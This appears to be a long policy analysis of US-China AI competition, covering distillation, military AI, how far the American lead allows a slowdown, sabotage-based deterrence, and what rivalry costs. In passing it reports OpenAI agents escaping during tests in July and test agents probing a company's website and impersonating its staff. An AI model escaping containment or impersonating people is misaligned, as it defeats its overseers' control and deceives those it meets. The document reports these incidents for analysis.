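Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. In spring 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reported that in July talks Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. The two governments therefore disagree about whether distillation is acceptable, and an inspector could not settle that by finding out who did what.

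Companies also have trouble telling distillation from ordinary use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach through ordinary use. A company can look for suspicious patterns, check who its customers are or show less of a model's reasoning, but each measure makes the product somewhat worse for legitimate users.

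Amodei wants the US government to crack down on unauthorised distillation. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that this is a commercial concern presented as a security threat. It can be both, because a company that copies Claude cheaply takes Anthropic's customers and also shortens the American lead that Amodei's plan for a slowdown depends on.

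### Military AI

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, said the aim was to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The programme is vigilance by the strictest definition, since its stated purpose was to offset a named rival. China had already accused the United States, in its 2019 defence white paper, of using technological innovation to pursue absolute military superiority. In September 2025 China showed its own uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing.

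Amodei's warning about Chinese drones would probably not reassure a Chinese general. Shultz points out that Anthropic has supported the American military during its war with Iran, and that it is the United States that now relies on AI for military dominance. Shultz is openly hostile to Amodei, and he has no doubt that China's armed forces also use AI in alarming ways. But if Chinese planners judge the United States by what its forces already do, they have reason to arm regardless of what Amodei intends.

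Neither country has accepted much outside restraint. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of principles, but the United States and China did not.

### How far a lead can stretch

In January 2026 Amodei called even a substantial slowdown in AI development untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he thought democracies could slow down, but by no more than their lead over those countries. If they slowed by more, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead, run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps gain a decisive military advantage.

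In this argument, the American lead allows a fixed total delay. Suppose China is seven months behind and progresses as fast as the United States would have without a slowdown. If American developers stop completely, China catches up in seven months. If they go at half speed, it takes 14 months, and at three-quarters speed it takes 28. A milder slowdown can therefore last longer, but in each case the Americans reach the point where China catches up seven months later than they otherwise would have.

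A seven-month lead is realistic. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Amodei, who puts the usual lead at no more than 6 to 12 months, hopes to gain a year or two for safety research. By his figures, even a 12-month lead would allow only the shorter of those delays, and using all of it would leave the United States with no lead.

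Lifland suspects that Amodei believes a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, although Amodei does not say so outright. Lifland expects the necessary work to take many years. If China refused a deal, Lifland would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while also trying to slow China down. Slowing China would allow more time for the necessary work, but it would require another form of vigilance.

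The budget could also be larger than the lead if Chinese progress depends on American progress. Suppose half of China's speed comes from copying American models and methods. If American developers stopped, China would move at half speed and need 14 months to close a seven-month gap. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The more Chinese progress depends on distillation, the less likely China would be to race ahead by itself if the Americans slowed down.

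The United States leads China by more in computing power than in models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its sample of large AI systems and China about 15%, though the sample covered only a fraction of the world's AI computing power. Anthropic likewise describes the democracies' lead in compute as "substantial". With so few chips, China might catch up but then struggle to build a lead. If so, American developers that slowed too much could return to full speed and probably regain the lead, and L would be smaller than Amodei fears. His argument is stronger if even a brief Chinese lead would be decisive.

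This lead in compute comes partly from the chip controls, which Amodei wants to keep. He also wants AI companies to improve their security. His plan would therefore have the United States race less while keeping or increasing its other forms of vigilance. To Beijing, it would look like an offer to stop extending the American lead if China accepted that lead permanently.

Bauschard raises a more basic problem. A country can lead in one kind of AI and trail in another. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories. Military domination by drones would also take minerals, energy, factories and trained units. The United States therefore can't infer from a seven-month lead on tests of AI models how long it could slow down before the military balance changed. That time could be much longer than seven months, or shorter if China were already ahead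 in making drones.

### From a narrow ban to a full pause

Governments could avoid the limit set by the lead if they agreed to slow down together. Such agreements range from a ban on a few dangerous uses of AI to a full pause in development. Amodei told the Security Council on September 23 that governments should begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

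This order makes sense given the exploitation loss in each case. If the United States gave up AI-designed pathogens and China secretly did not, the United States would face a serious danger, but it would not have lost ground in AI generally. Both governments also have their own reasons to keep such pathogens from terrorists. A pause is at the other extreme, because a side that stopped development while its rival secretly continued could lose its whole position in AI. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

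In a television interview in September, he said the two countries could probably agree to ban AI-made biological weapons, since "even the Chinese don't want that". Shultz took offence at the word "even". The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is a better reason for caution, because it shows that a government may break such a ban even when it seems to have little to gain.

### What the governments have agreed

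During Trump's visit in May, the two presidents agreed to hold government talks on AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework and that long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. China's commerce ministry said in September that the first dialogue had taken place, although Biden administration officials had already discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

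Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, shortly before Xi came to Washington in September, and proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump showed much less interest in public. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He added that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said that AI must always remain under human control.

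In a fact sheet published late on September 25, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China, its next meeting due by November, and a communication channel for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The fact sheet did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

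| Subject | Where the record is | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts of a Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 | Any way to check |
| Regular dialogue on AI | Chinese statement in May 2026; White House fact sheet in September | What it could decide |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet, September 2026 | Which incidents count; what each side must report |
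| Need for "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks after Shenzhen | Nearly everything |
| AI "always under human control" | Chinese account of Shenzhen | What counts as control |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's CNBC interview | Which decisions; how far in advance; any way to check |

Bessent described the military agreement in two ways. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. Only the first version would forbid this. A government could also claim that a human was involved because an officer had approved a list of targets the day before.

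Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Checking compliance would be harder than counting missiles, because an autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one can look identical, and a software update could turn one into the other. Each side would probably have to rely on the other's reluctance to let machines start a war. That reluctance may be real, and Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. But an army that expects to lose battles by waiting for human approval has a strong reason to let its weapons act without it.

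The incident channel requires much less of either side. The Center for American Progress argued before the September talks that pacing requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust, and the same is true of warnings about escaped AI agents. If the OpenAI agents that escaped in July had broken into a Chinese electricity company, Beijing might have suspected the American government. Washington would have wanted to explain what had happened, even if it didn't expect China to do the same in return.

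However, a government that had ordered the attack would also blame an escaped agent. To be believed, the caller might have to share logs of what the agent did, and those logs could reveal how the model works. The other side also has to answer the call. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Sabotage as a policy

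Some strategists would rely on threats instead of agreements. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They named it after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. In their version, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They believe the great powers are already in this position and that governments should make it more stable.

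The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival was building. It could then interfere covertly, for example by having an insider tamper with training data or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. If this failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or cooling. The next step would be missile or bomb strikes, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, the state could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

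The threat of sabotage can change the game. Suppose sabotage foils half of all attempts to exploit a relaxed rival. In the basic game, G then falls on average from 3 to 1.5 and L from 6 to 3. G is now less than the cost of vigilance, c = 2, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma with a threshold of 67%. But each side has to keep the spies and hackers who make the threat believable. If they cost each side 1, each would end at 9 when both stopped racing, saving only half as much as by relaxing completely.

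Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each state would have to keep track of its rival's large data centres, its chip supplies, the abilities of its unreleased models and how much of its research was done by AI. It would also have to keep finding new ways into the rival's systems, since engineers repair flaws and replace equipment. The policy would therefore replace some of the racing with permanent monitoring and preparation for attack.

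Critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's AI work for threats of sabotage to deter them. A nuclear attack is obvious, whereas a laboratory can move from useful AI to a bid for dominance without any outwardly visible change. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Sabotage has to come before the rival has done anything irreversible, so the state threatening it must recognise the right moment in advance.

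Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI projects are hard to keep secret, because thousands of people work on them and a capable intelligence service could read many of their messages. They also suggest that states discuss which projects would count as destabilising, and use AI systems to carry out inspections without exposing secrets. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, focuses on the point at which AI would carry out AI research with little or no human help, since this could lead to a sudden jump in capability. That is a clearer line than "superintelligence", but companies are approaching it gradually, so a rival would have to decide how much AI-run research is too much.

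The policy also depends on both sides remaining vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences partly because each side's ability to retaliate helped to prevent war. A comparable rule for AI would require Anthropic to leave its systems open to Chinese saboteurs while it is fixing thousands of flaws. Thieves could also use those flaws to copy the model. A state that secured its data centres for ordinary reasons, such as preventing theft, might therefore appear to be preparing to break out of the arrangement.

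Escalation is the most obvious danger. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce it by having governments explain the steps of escalation to each other beforehand and by building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also expand the range of cyberattacks, to give leaders alternatives to bombing. These measures would help if both sides agreed on what a given attack meant. But a government might not know whether sabotage or an ordinary error had caused a training run to fail, and even if it was sure of sabotage, it might not know who was responsible.

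A preventive attack can also hit an innocent target. Suppose a government counts a rival's decisive lead as a loss of 100 and retaliation as a loss of 20, and expects an attack to prevent the lead half the time. It should attack once it is more than 40% sure that the rival is making a bid for dominance. In the earlier example of a test with a 5% rate of false alarms, the inspector was about 51% sure of a violation after an alarm. A government with the same evidence would attack, and almost half of such attacks would hit a rival that had done nothing wrong.

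Even a successful attack may have only a temporary effect. The Stuxnet computer worm is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq continued its nuclear work in secret and spent more on it. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that deterrence succeeds when nobody has to attack, and that states would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project even if nobody had named the practice. This is a fair reason to plan for sabotage but a less persuasive reason to depend on it, because states would still be tempted after each attack and the target would be better hidden.

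### Whether slowing down is safer

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that the United States and China want to avoid a catastrophe but have declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. If she is right, the practical alternative to the present race may be for one country to slow down alone, and faster development could be more stable than that.

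Two of the models discussed earlier give this some support. In Fearon's model, larger stocks of weapons can be more stable, and in Stafford and colleagues' model, catching up can make a laggard safer. Faster progress in defensive AI could also make computer networks harder to attack.

But these arguments favour speed only if both sides advance together and safety keeps up. If the United States accelerated and China could not, the gap would grow, and so might China's willingness to take risks. Fearon also considers weapons that do not endanger their owners, such as missiles, whereas Amodei worries about losing control of the AI itself. A larger stock of powerful AI may therefore make the rivalry more stable but increase the danger from the AI.

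Other critics believe that talk of a race has helped create one. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, argues that the competition has held back an international framework for safe AI. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticises Amodei for treating China as an existential threat instead of a country of people with the same basic desires and fears as Americans. Shultz notes that Amodei offers no evidence for his suggestion that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. If Amodei is wrong, his warnings make Americans less confident that China would relax its vigilance, and that doubt alone can prevent cooperation in a trust dilemma.

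Rhetoric doesn't explain all of the competition, however. Export controls on chips and minerals do damage no matter how they are described. Bauschard, who thinks the case for the race is mostly assertion, still agrees that the United States could not simply stop while China continued. American companies also race each other, and would do so without a Chinese rival.

Bauschard is more convincing on what a large American lead might provoke. He cites FP Analytics, which warned in a 2025 report that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Chinese leaders would be acting on their beliefs about American progress, which may differ from how close the companies really are. When an American executive tells investors that such systems are a year or two away, Chinese planners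 have to judge whether the forecast is sincere or meant to attract investment.

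## How much of the bill would disappear if rivals relaxed

Governments and AI companies justify a lot of spending by pointing to rivals, but much of it would continue without them, because customers would still want AI, criminals would still break into computers, and other states would still have armies. The cost of mutual vigilance is the avoidable spending, which would stop if every rival relaxed and nothing else changed.

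Total spending overstates how much rivals could stop spending if they relaxed. A country would keep some forces even without its main rival, and a cloud company would still buy chips to serve its customers. A government cannot recover the price of a missile by scrapping it, and may have to pay to dismantle it. Totals can also count the same money twice, when one company's spending funds another's investment. The net saving can be smaller still than the avoidable spending, because a side that relaxes also gives up any other benefit its vigilance brought.

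### The Cold War bill

The estimate that American nuclear weapons cost $5.5 trillion from 1940 to 1996 comes from *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 book from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. That is about 29% of all American military spending in those years, according to *Nuclear Reckoning* in Issues in Science and Technology. *Atomic Audit*'s editor, Schwartz (1998), writes in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* that the least certain part is the $1.2 trillion for ordinary forces that also had nuclear weapons. He assumed that 15% of those forces' cost was nuclear, and assuming 20% would add $400 billion.

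American leaders often thought that far fewer weapons would be enough. In 1957 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, believed that 720 warheads on submarines would deter the Soviet Union. The United States already had almost six times as many. In 1964 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought that 400 megatons of explosive power would soon be enough, about 2% of the almost 17,000 megatons in the stockpile. Cutting the stockpile to that level would not have saved 98% of the money, because the explosives were fairly cheap and most of the money went on bombers, missiles, submarines and the systems that controlled them.

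Some of the excess had little to do with the Soviet Union. According to Schwartz, the air force and the navy built weapons partly to deny each other an advantage in the budget. The United States also spent more than $400 billion on air defences, much of it after officials had learned that Soviet bombers posed no large-scale threat. It could have stopped that spending alone without suffering an exploitation loss, so eliminating this waste did not require mutual relaxation.

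The end of the Cold War gives a rough idea of how much a country saves when a rival relaxes. Schwartz estimated that annual American nuclear costs fell by $22 billion, or 39%, between 1990 and 1998, to about $35 billion. The same share of $5.5 trillion would be $2.1 trillion. Russia still had thousands of warheads in 1998, so a fuller relaxation might have saved more. But the remaining $35 billion included the clean-up of old weapons plants, which would have been necessary whatever Russia did.

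*Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (Congressional Budget Office, 2025) projects that American nuclear forces will cost $946 billion over ten years, a quarter more than the office estimated two years earlier. The total includes $357 billion to operate the forces, $309 billion to modernise missiles, bombers, submarines and their weapons, $72 billion for laboratories, $79 billion for command and early warning, and $129 billion for likely cost growth. Landay of Reuters notes that it leaves out an 81% overrun on the Sentinel, a new land-based missile.

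If Russia and China both relaxed, the modernisation programme would be the easiest part of the bill for the United States to cut. The country would still have to run whatever forces it kept, and it would want early warning of an attack by any nuclear state, including North Korea. Cancelling half of the modernisation and a quarter of the operations would save about $244 billion, or 26% of the bill. Those shares are guesses, but they illustrate why most of the bill would remain even after a large cut in weapons.

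World military spending is a much looser guide. The Swedish institute SIPRI (2026) put it at $2,887 billion in 2025. The United States and China accounted for $1,290 billion of this, which is the most they could save by relaxing towards each other. If a fifth of each budget existed only because of the other country, the avoidable part would be $258 billion. The true share is hard to find because countries arm for many reasons. Ukraine spent $84 billion, 40% of its national income, fighting off an invasion, and Nigeria raised its spending by 55% as insurgencies worsened.

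Algeria and Morocco are the closest thing in SIPRI's figures to a rivalry between just two countries. Together they spent about $32 billion on their militaries in 2025, largely because of tensions with each other, above all over Western Sahara. Changes in military spending can also be a misleading measure of rivalry. American military spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, mainly because Washington gave less military aid to other countries.

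### What AI companies are buying

*AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) projects that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will invest more than $720 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, nearly three times what they invested two years earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' forecasts and gets $720 billion to $740 billion. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter. Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. About $28 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion that quarter went to parts of the company other than its cloud business.

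Much of the investment seems to meet real demand. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes demand for AI as hot, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says demand for chips still exceeds supply. While customers wait for capacity, a company that relaxed would probably rent its spare chips to them instead of buying fewer.

However, some of those customers are the rivals themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Its cloud suppliers count their share of that spending as demand, whether Anthropic uses the chips to serve customers or to keep up with OpenAI.

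If rivals relaxed, they might still build much the same data centres, but later. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said it might be "more convenient" to spread the investment over 25 years. At 8% interest, postponing $100 billion of spending for a year saves about $7 billion, far less than cancelling it would.

The losses of frontier developers are a poor measure of the cost of vigilance. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, adds that this excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay. Anthropic, which is in the same race, took in $16.96 billion over the same period and had an operating loss of only $567 million, though its compute bill was about 17 times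 that loss. It had made a profit the quarter before, but its costs jumped (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

The companies' losses also include money that customers save through lower prices. OpenAI regained momentum partly through "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If the two companies stopped undercutting each other, their losses would shrink, but they would use just as many chips and as much electricity and labour.

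The table sorts the main kinds of spending by what they are for.

| | Useful in itself | Only keeps pace | Defence against a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Chips that serve paying customers | Capacity that a company buys early so that a rival cannot | Guarded sites for unreleased models |
| Research and training | Better products and safety research | Repeating a rival's discovery, or rushing to match its release | Learning how a rival's models could attack |
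| Sales | Helping new customers use AI | Taking customers from each other | None |
| Security | Keeping out criminals | None | Keeping out a rival's spies |

Even the companies might struggle to work out how much of their spending is due to rivalry, because the same spending can serve other purposes. A training run meant to match a rival's model usually gives customers a better product too, and security guards stop thieves as well as spies.

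### An illustrative range

An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the shares. Suppose that 80% of a $730 billion investment by the four large companies, or $584 billion, is for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had costs of about $41 billion in the third quarter, including stock pay, or $164 billion at an annual rate. Suppose that 60% of this paid for compute. Excluding that share, to avoid counting the same data centres twice, leaves $66 billion for staff, marketing and everything else. Suppose also that the six companies together spend $5 billion on security.

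| | Yearly spending | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centres | $584bn | 5%: $29bn | 15%: $88bn | 40%: $234bn |
| Other costs at OpenAI and Anthropic | $66bn | 10%: $7bn | 25%: $16bn | 50%: $33bn |
| Security | $5bn | 10%: $0.5bn | 25%: $1bn | 50%: $2.5bn |
| Avoidable spending | | $36bn | $105bn | $269bn |

Avoidable spending is between 5% and 41% of the $655 billion total. Nearly all of that range comes from the first row, where each percentage point is about $6 billion, more than the whole security budget. If companies postponed three quarters of the avoidable data centre spending in the middle case by a year rather than cancelling it, the middle total would fall from $105 billion to about $44 billion.

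The shortage of chips supports the low end of the range. The contest models would support the high end if a lead of a few months were extremely valuable. The speed of the build-up is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies can also build too much by overestimating demand, and relaxing towards a rival would not correct that mistake.

### Cyber defence

Cyber defence is the hardest spending to attribute to rivalry. The research company Gartner forecast in 2025 that the world would spend $240 billion on information security in 2026. Nearly all of this protects banks, hospitals, shops and governments from many attackers, so it does not belong in the bill for AI rivalry. But AI companies secure their own systems against both rivals and criminals.

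The threat from attackers other than rivals is growing. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, but because the total has more than doubled, the number they exploit has too, to about 1,400. A company cannot know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, so it has to examine far more than it needs to fix.

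A company can spend money on security partly because of a rival and still have no reason to stop when the rival relaxes. Suppose fixing a flaw costs 1 and a break-in would cost 100. If a rival has a 3% chance of using the flaw and criminals have a 2% chance, the repair prevents an expected loss of 5. If the rival relaxes, the repair still prevents an expected loss of 2, so the company makes it anyway and saves nothing. It would skip the repair only if the criminals' chance were below 1%.

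An agreement between the leading developers would not keep strong hacking tools from other people for long. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. It also found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

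If the leading developers agreed today to stop making their models better at hacking but the makers of open models did not, criminals could still have tools as good as today's best within about seven months. Companies would have to keep improving their defences until then and maintain them afterwards. A deal between the United States and China also would not bind North Korea, whose hackers, according to the FBI, stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

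Some security measures, such as keeping a model's weights on computers with no outside connection or screening staff for foreign ties, make sense mainly against a powerful intelligence service. The United States and China could save money by relaxing these measures together, but only if no third state could steal the weights.

### Costs outside the budget

Rivals can also sacrifice safety for speed, a loss that does not appear in any accounts. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangers, down from months. People familiar with the tests blamed competition, while OpenAI said that automation had made testing faster. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety rules to let it loosen its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change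 and to remain more protective than the rival. Developers do not always give in to the pressure to hurry. In 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra and Anthropic held back new models.

Secrecy accounts for little of the recorded spending on nuclear weapons, but it can add a lot to other costs. The American Institute of Physics (1998) lists $3.1 billion for nuclear secrecy in its summary of *Atomic Audit*, or 0.05% of the total. Yet Schwartz blames secrecy for much of the duplication in American war plans, which sometimes aimed dozens of warheads at a site that one could have destroyed. In 1974 the defence secretary asked for forces able to destroy 70% of the industry that the Soviet Union would need to recover from a nuclear war. Staff took this to mean 70% of every factory. The misreading created a requirement for perhaps several thousand extra weapons, and reviewers didn't catch it for years.

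Secrecy makes AI companies repeat each other's research. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only a minority of it went to the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments and other work. A rival that doesn't know an experiment failed may pay to run it again. Some repetition is useful, because a second team may catch a mistake or find a better method, and nobody has measured how much of it is wasted.

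Rushing a project can also add costs later. Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* adds about $340 billion for future dismantling and clean-up to the money already spent. Schwartz attributes the size of the clean-up partly to the government putting weapons production ahead of everything else.

AI accidents are harder to blame on haste. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that agents in an outside company's alignment tests had probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff the month before, though they reached no private data. OpenAI's agents that escaped in July were also being tested. Because both incidents happened during tests, a slower race with more testing could produce more of them unless testers also contained their agents better.

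The risk of a disaster could still outweigh every other cost. If racing adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident that would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. If it adds one full percentage point, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, about as much as all the avoidable spending in the middle case. Current evidence is too weak to choose between these two estimates.

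### What competition gives back

The best reason to keep rivals competing is that competition can make AI cheaper and better. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The estimate rests mainly on five benchmarks, which *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) describes as covering mathematics, science and games of skill.

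Part of the fall comes from rivalry. The cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra for it until competition and better technology bring the price down. Martindale (2026), in *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, also describes rival models pushing companies to cut prices. Chip prices alone do not explain what customers pay. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that prices for AI output and for rented chips moved in opposite directions during 2026.

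Judging by OpenAI's figures, including the companies' losses would not make the curve much flatter, although Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, suspected it would. To cover its third-quarter costs, including stock pay, from the same sales, OpenAI would have had to charge about 2.35 times as much. Prices falling 13-fold a year drop by that factor in four months, so investors' subsidies can explain a few months of the decline but not several years of it.

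Better technology probably explains most of the rest. Roodman and Bye's comparison with other technologies implies that compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Together these would make AI 4.5 times cheaper a year and leave a factor of about 2.9 for everything else, including thinner profit margins. Margins cannot explain all of that, since no company could cut its margin almost threefold every year for five years. The threefold figure also applies only to training models, and the cost of running them may have fallen faster.

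This does not show how much rivalry contributes, because companies may search harder for better methods when they have competitors. A company without rivals would also want to cut its costs, but it would have less reason to pass the savings on. The 13-fold figure is also uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run AI models, cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

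Customers have also gained less than the benchmarks suggest. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that listed prices, adjusted for quality, roughly halve each year. But the price of a completed task has stopped falling, because newer models use more text to reason through each task. Customers may still be better off if they are paying the same for work that older models could not do.

Companies can compete on price without racing to build the most capable model. Under an agreement to pace the frontier, OpenAI and Anthropic could still cut the prices of everyday models, as they did in September 2026. Customers would lose mainly by waiting longer for new abilities. Suppose each year of progress adds $200 billion to AI's annual value to its users. If pacing kept the frontier six months behind where it would otherwise be, users would lose about $100 billion a year, almost as much as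 the avoidable spending in the middle case. If a year of progress were worth only $50 billion, they would lose $25 billion a year, and the companies would save about four times as much.

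## Ways to reduce vigilance without being exploited

A side that wants to relax safely can try to reduce its loss if its rival stays vigilant (L), reduce the rival's gain from cheating (G), or change what the two sides believe about each other. Small steps and conditional promises mainly reduce L. Shared technology, caps and penalties mainly reduce G, and costly gestures change beliefs.

### Small steps

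In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", a way for the United States to reduce tension with the Soviet Union without waiting for a treaty. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on the promised date, and invites the other to answer with a concession of its own choosing. It keeps making concessions for a while even if the other side doesn't respond, so that a suspicious rival has time to notice the pattern. It keeps its ability to retaliate throughout, and if the rival takes advantage of a concession, it responds only to that act.

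A side that relaxes alone in the basic game falls from 8 to 4. If it could relax by a tenth, it would lose only about 0.4, so it could take several such steps without a large loss, even if its rival didn't respond. Osgood's plan depends on each step causing only a small loss, so it is little help if one short lapse would give a rival a permanent advantage.

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. He invited the Soviet Union to follow but did not make the American cuts depend on its answer. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar cuts, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992.

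By mid-1992 the United States had brought home more than 2,000 ground-launched warheads, and Russia had collected the tactical weapons from the other former Soviet republics. Nobody inspected the cuts, and the two countries did not exchange figures. Outside estimates of the Soviet stockpile in 1991 differed by thousands of warheads, so when Russia later said it had cut its tactical weapons by three quarters, other countries could not tell how many were left. American officials have since accused Russia of keeping some of the weapons it had promised to give up.

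L was small here because both countries kept their long-range missiles. The Soviet army was also leaving eastern Europe, so the American artillery shells had lost most of their purpose. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, American officials worried more about who would control the Soviet warheads than about a Soviet attack. AI developers have no reserve comparable to those missiles. Their closest equivalent to Osgood's plan is OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators, which came within hours of Anthropic's.

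### Promises that take effect together

Even with small steps, one side has to go first. A conditional commitment removes that risk. Suppose A and B can each sign a promise to relax that takes effect only if the other signs too. If A signs and B does not, A stays vigilant and keeps 8 instead of falling to 4. If both sign, each gets 10. Signing can't leave A worse off, however little it trusts B. This is true even when G is 3, provided the promise is binding, because neither side can then break it to get 11.

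A conditional promise protects the party making it from a rival that refuses to sign, but not from one that signs and cheats, so the parties still need verification. Such a promise between companies may also break antitrust law.

The parties also have to decide how many states or developers must join before an agreement takes effect. The 1996 treaty against nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can block it, and several have. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, needed only 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's use of the harmful chemicals, and it took effect in 1989. An AI agreement could take effect once its members controlled most frontier compute, but a developer that stayed out could then exploit all of them.

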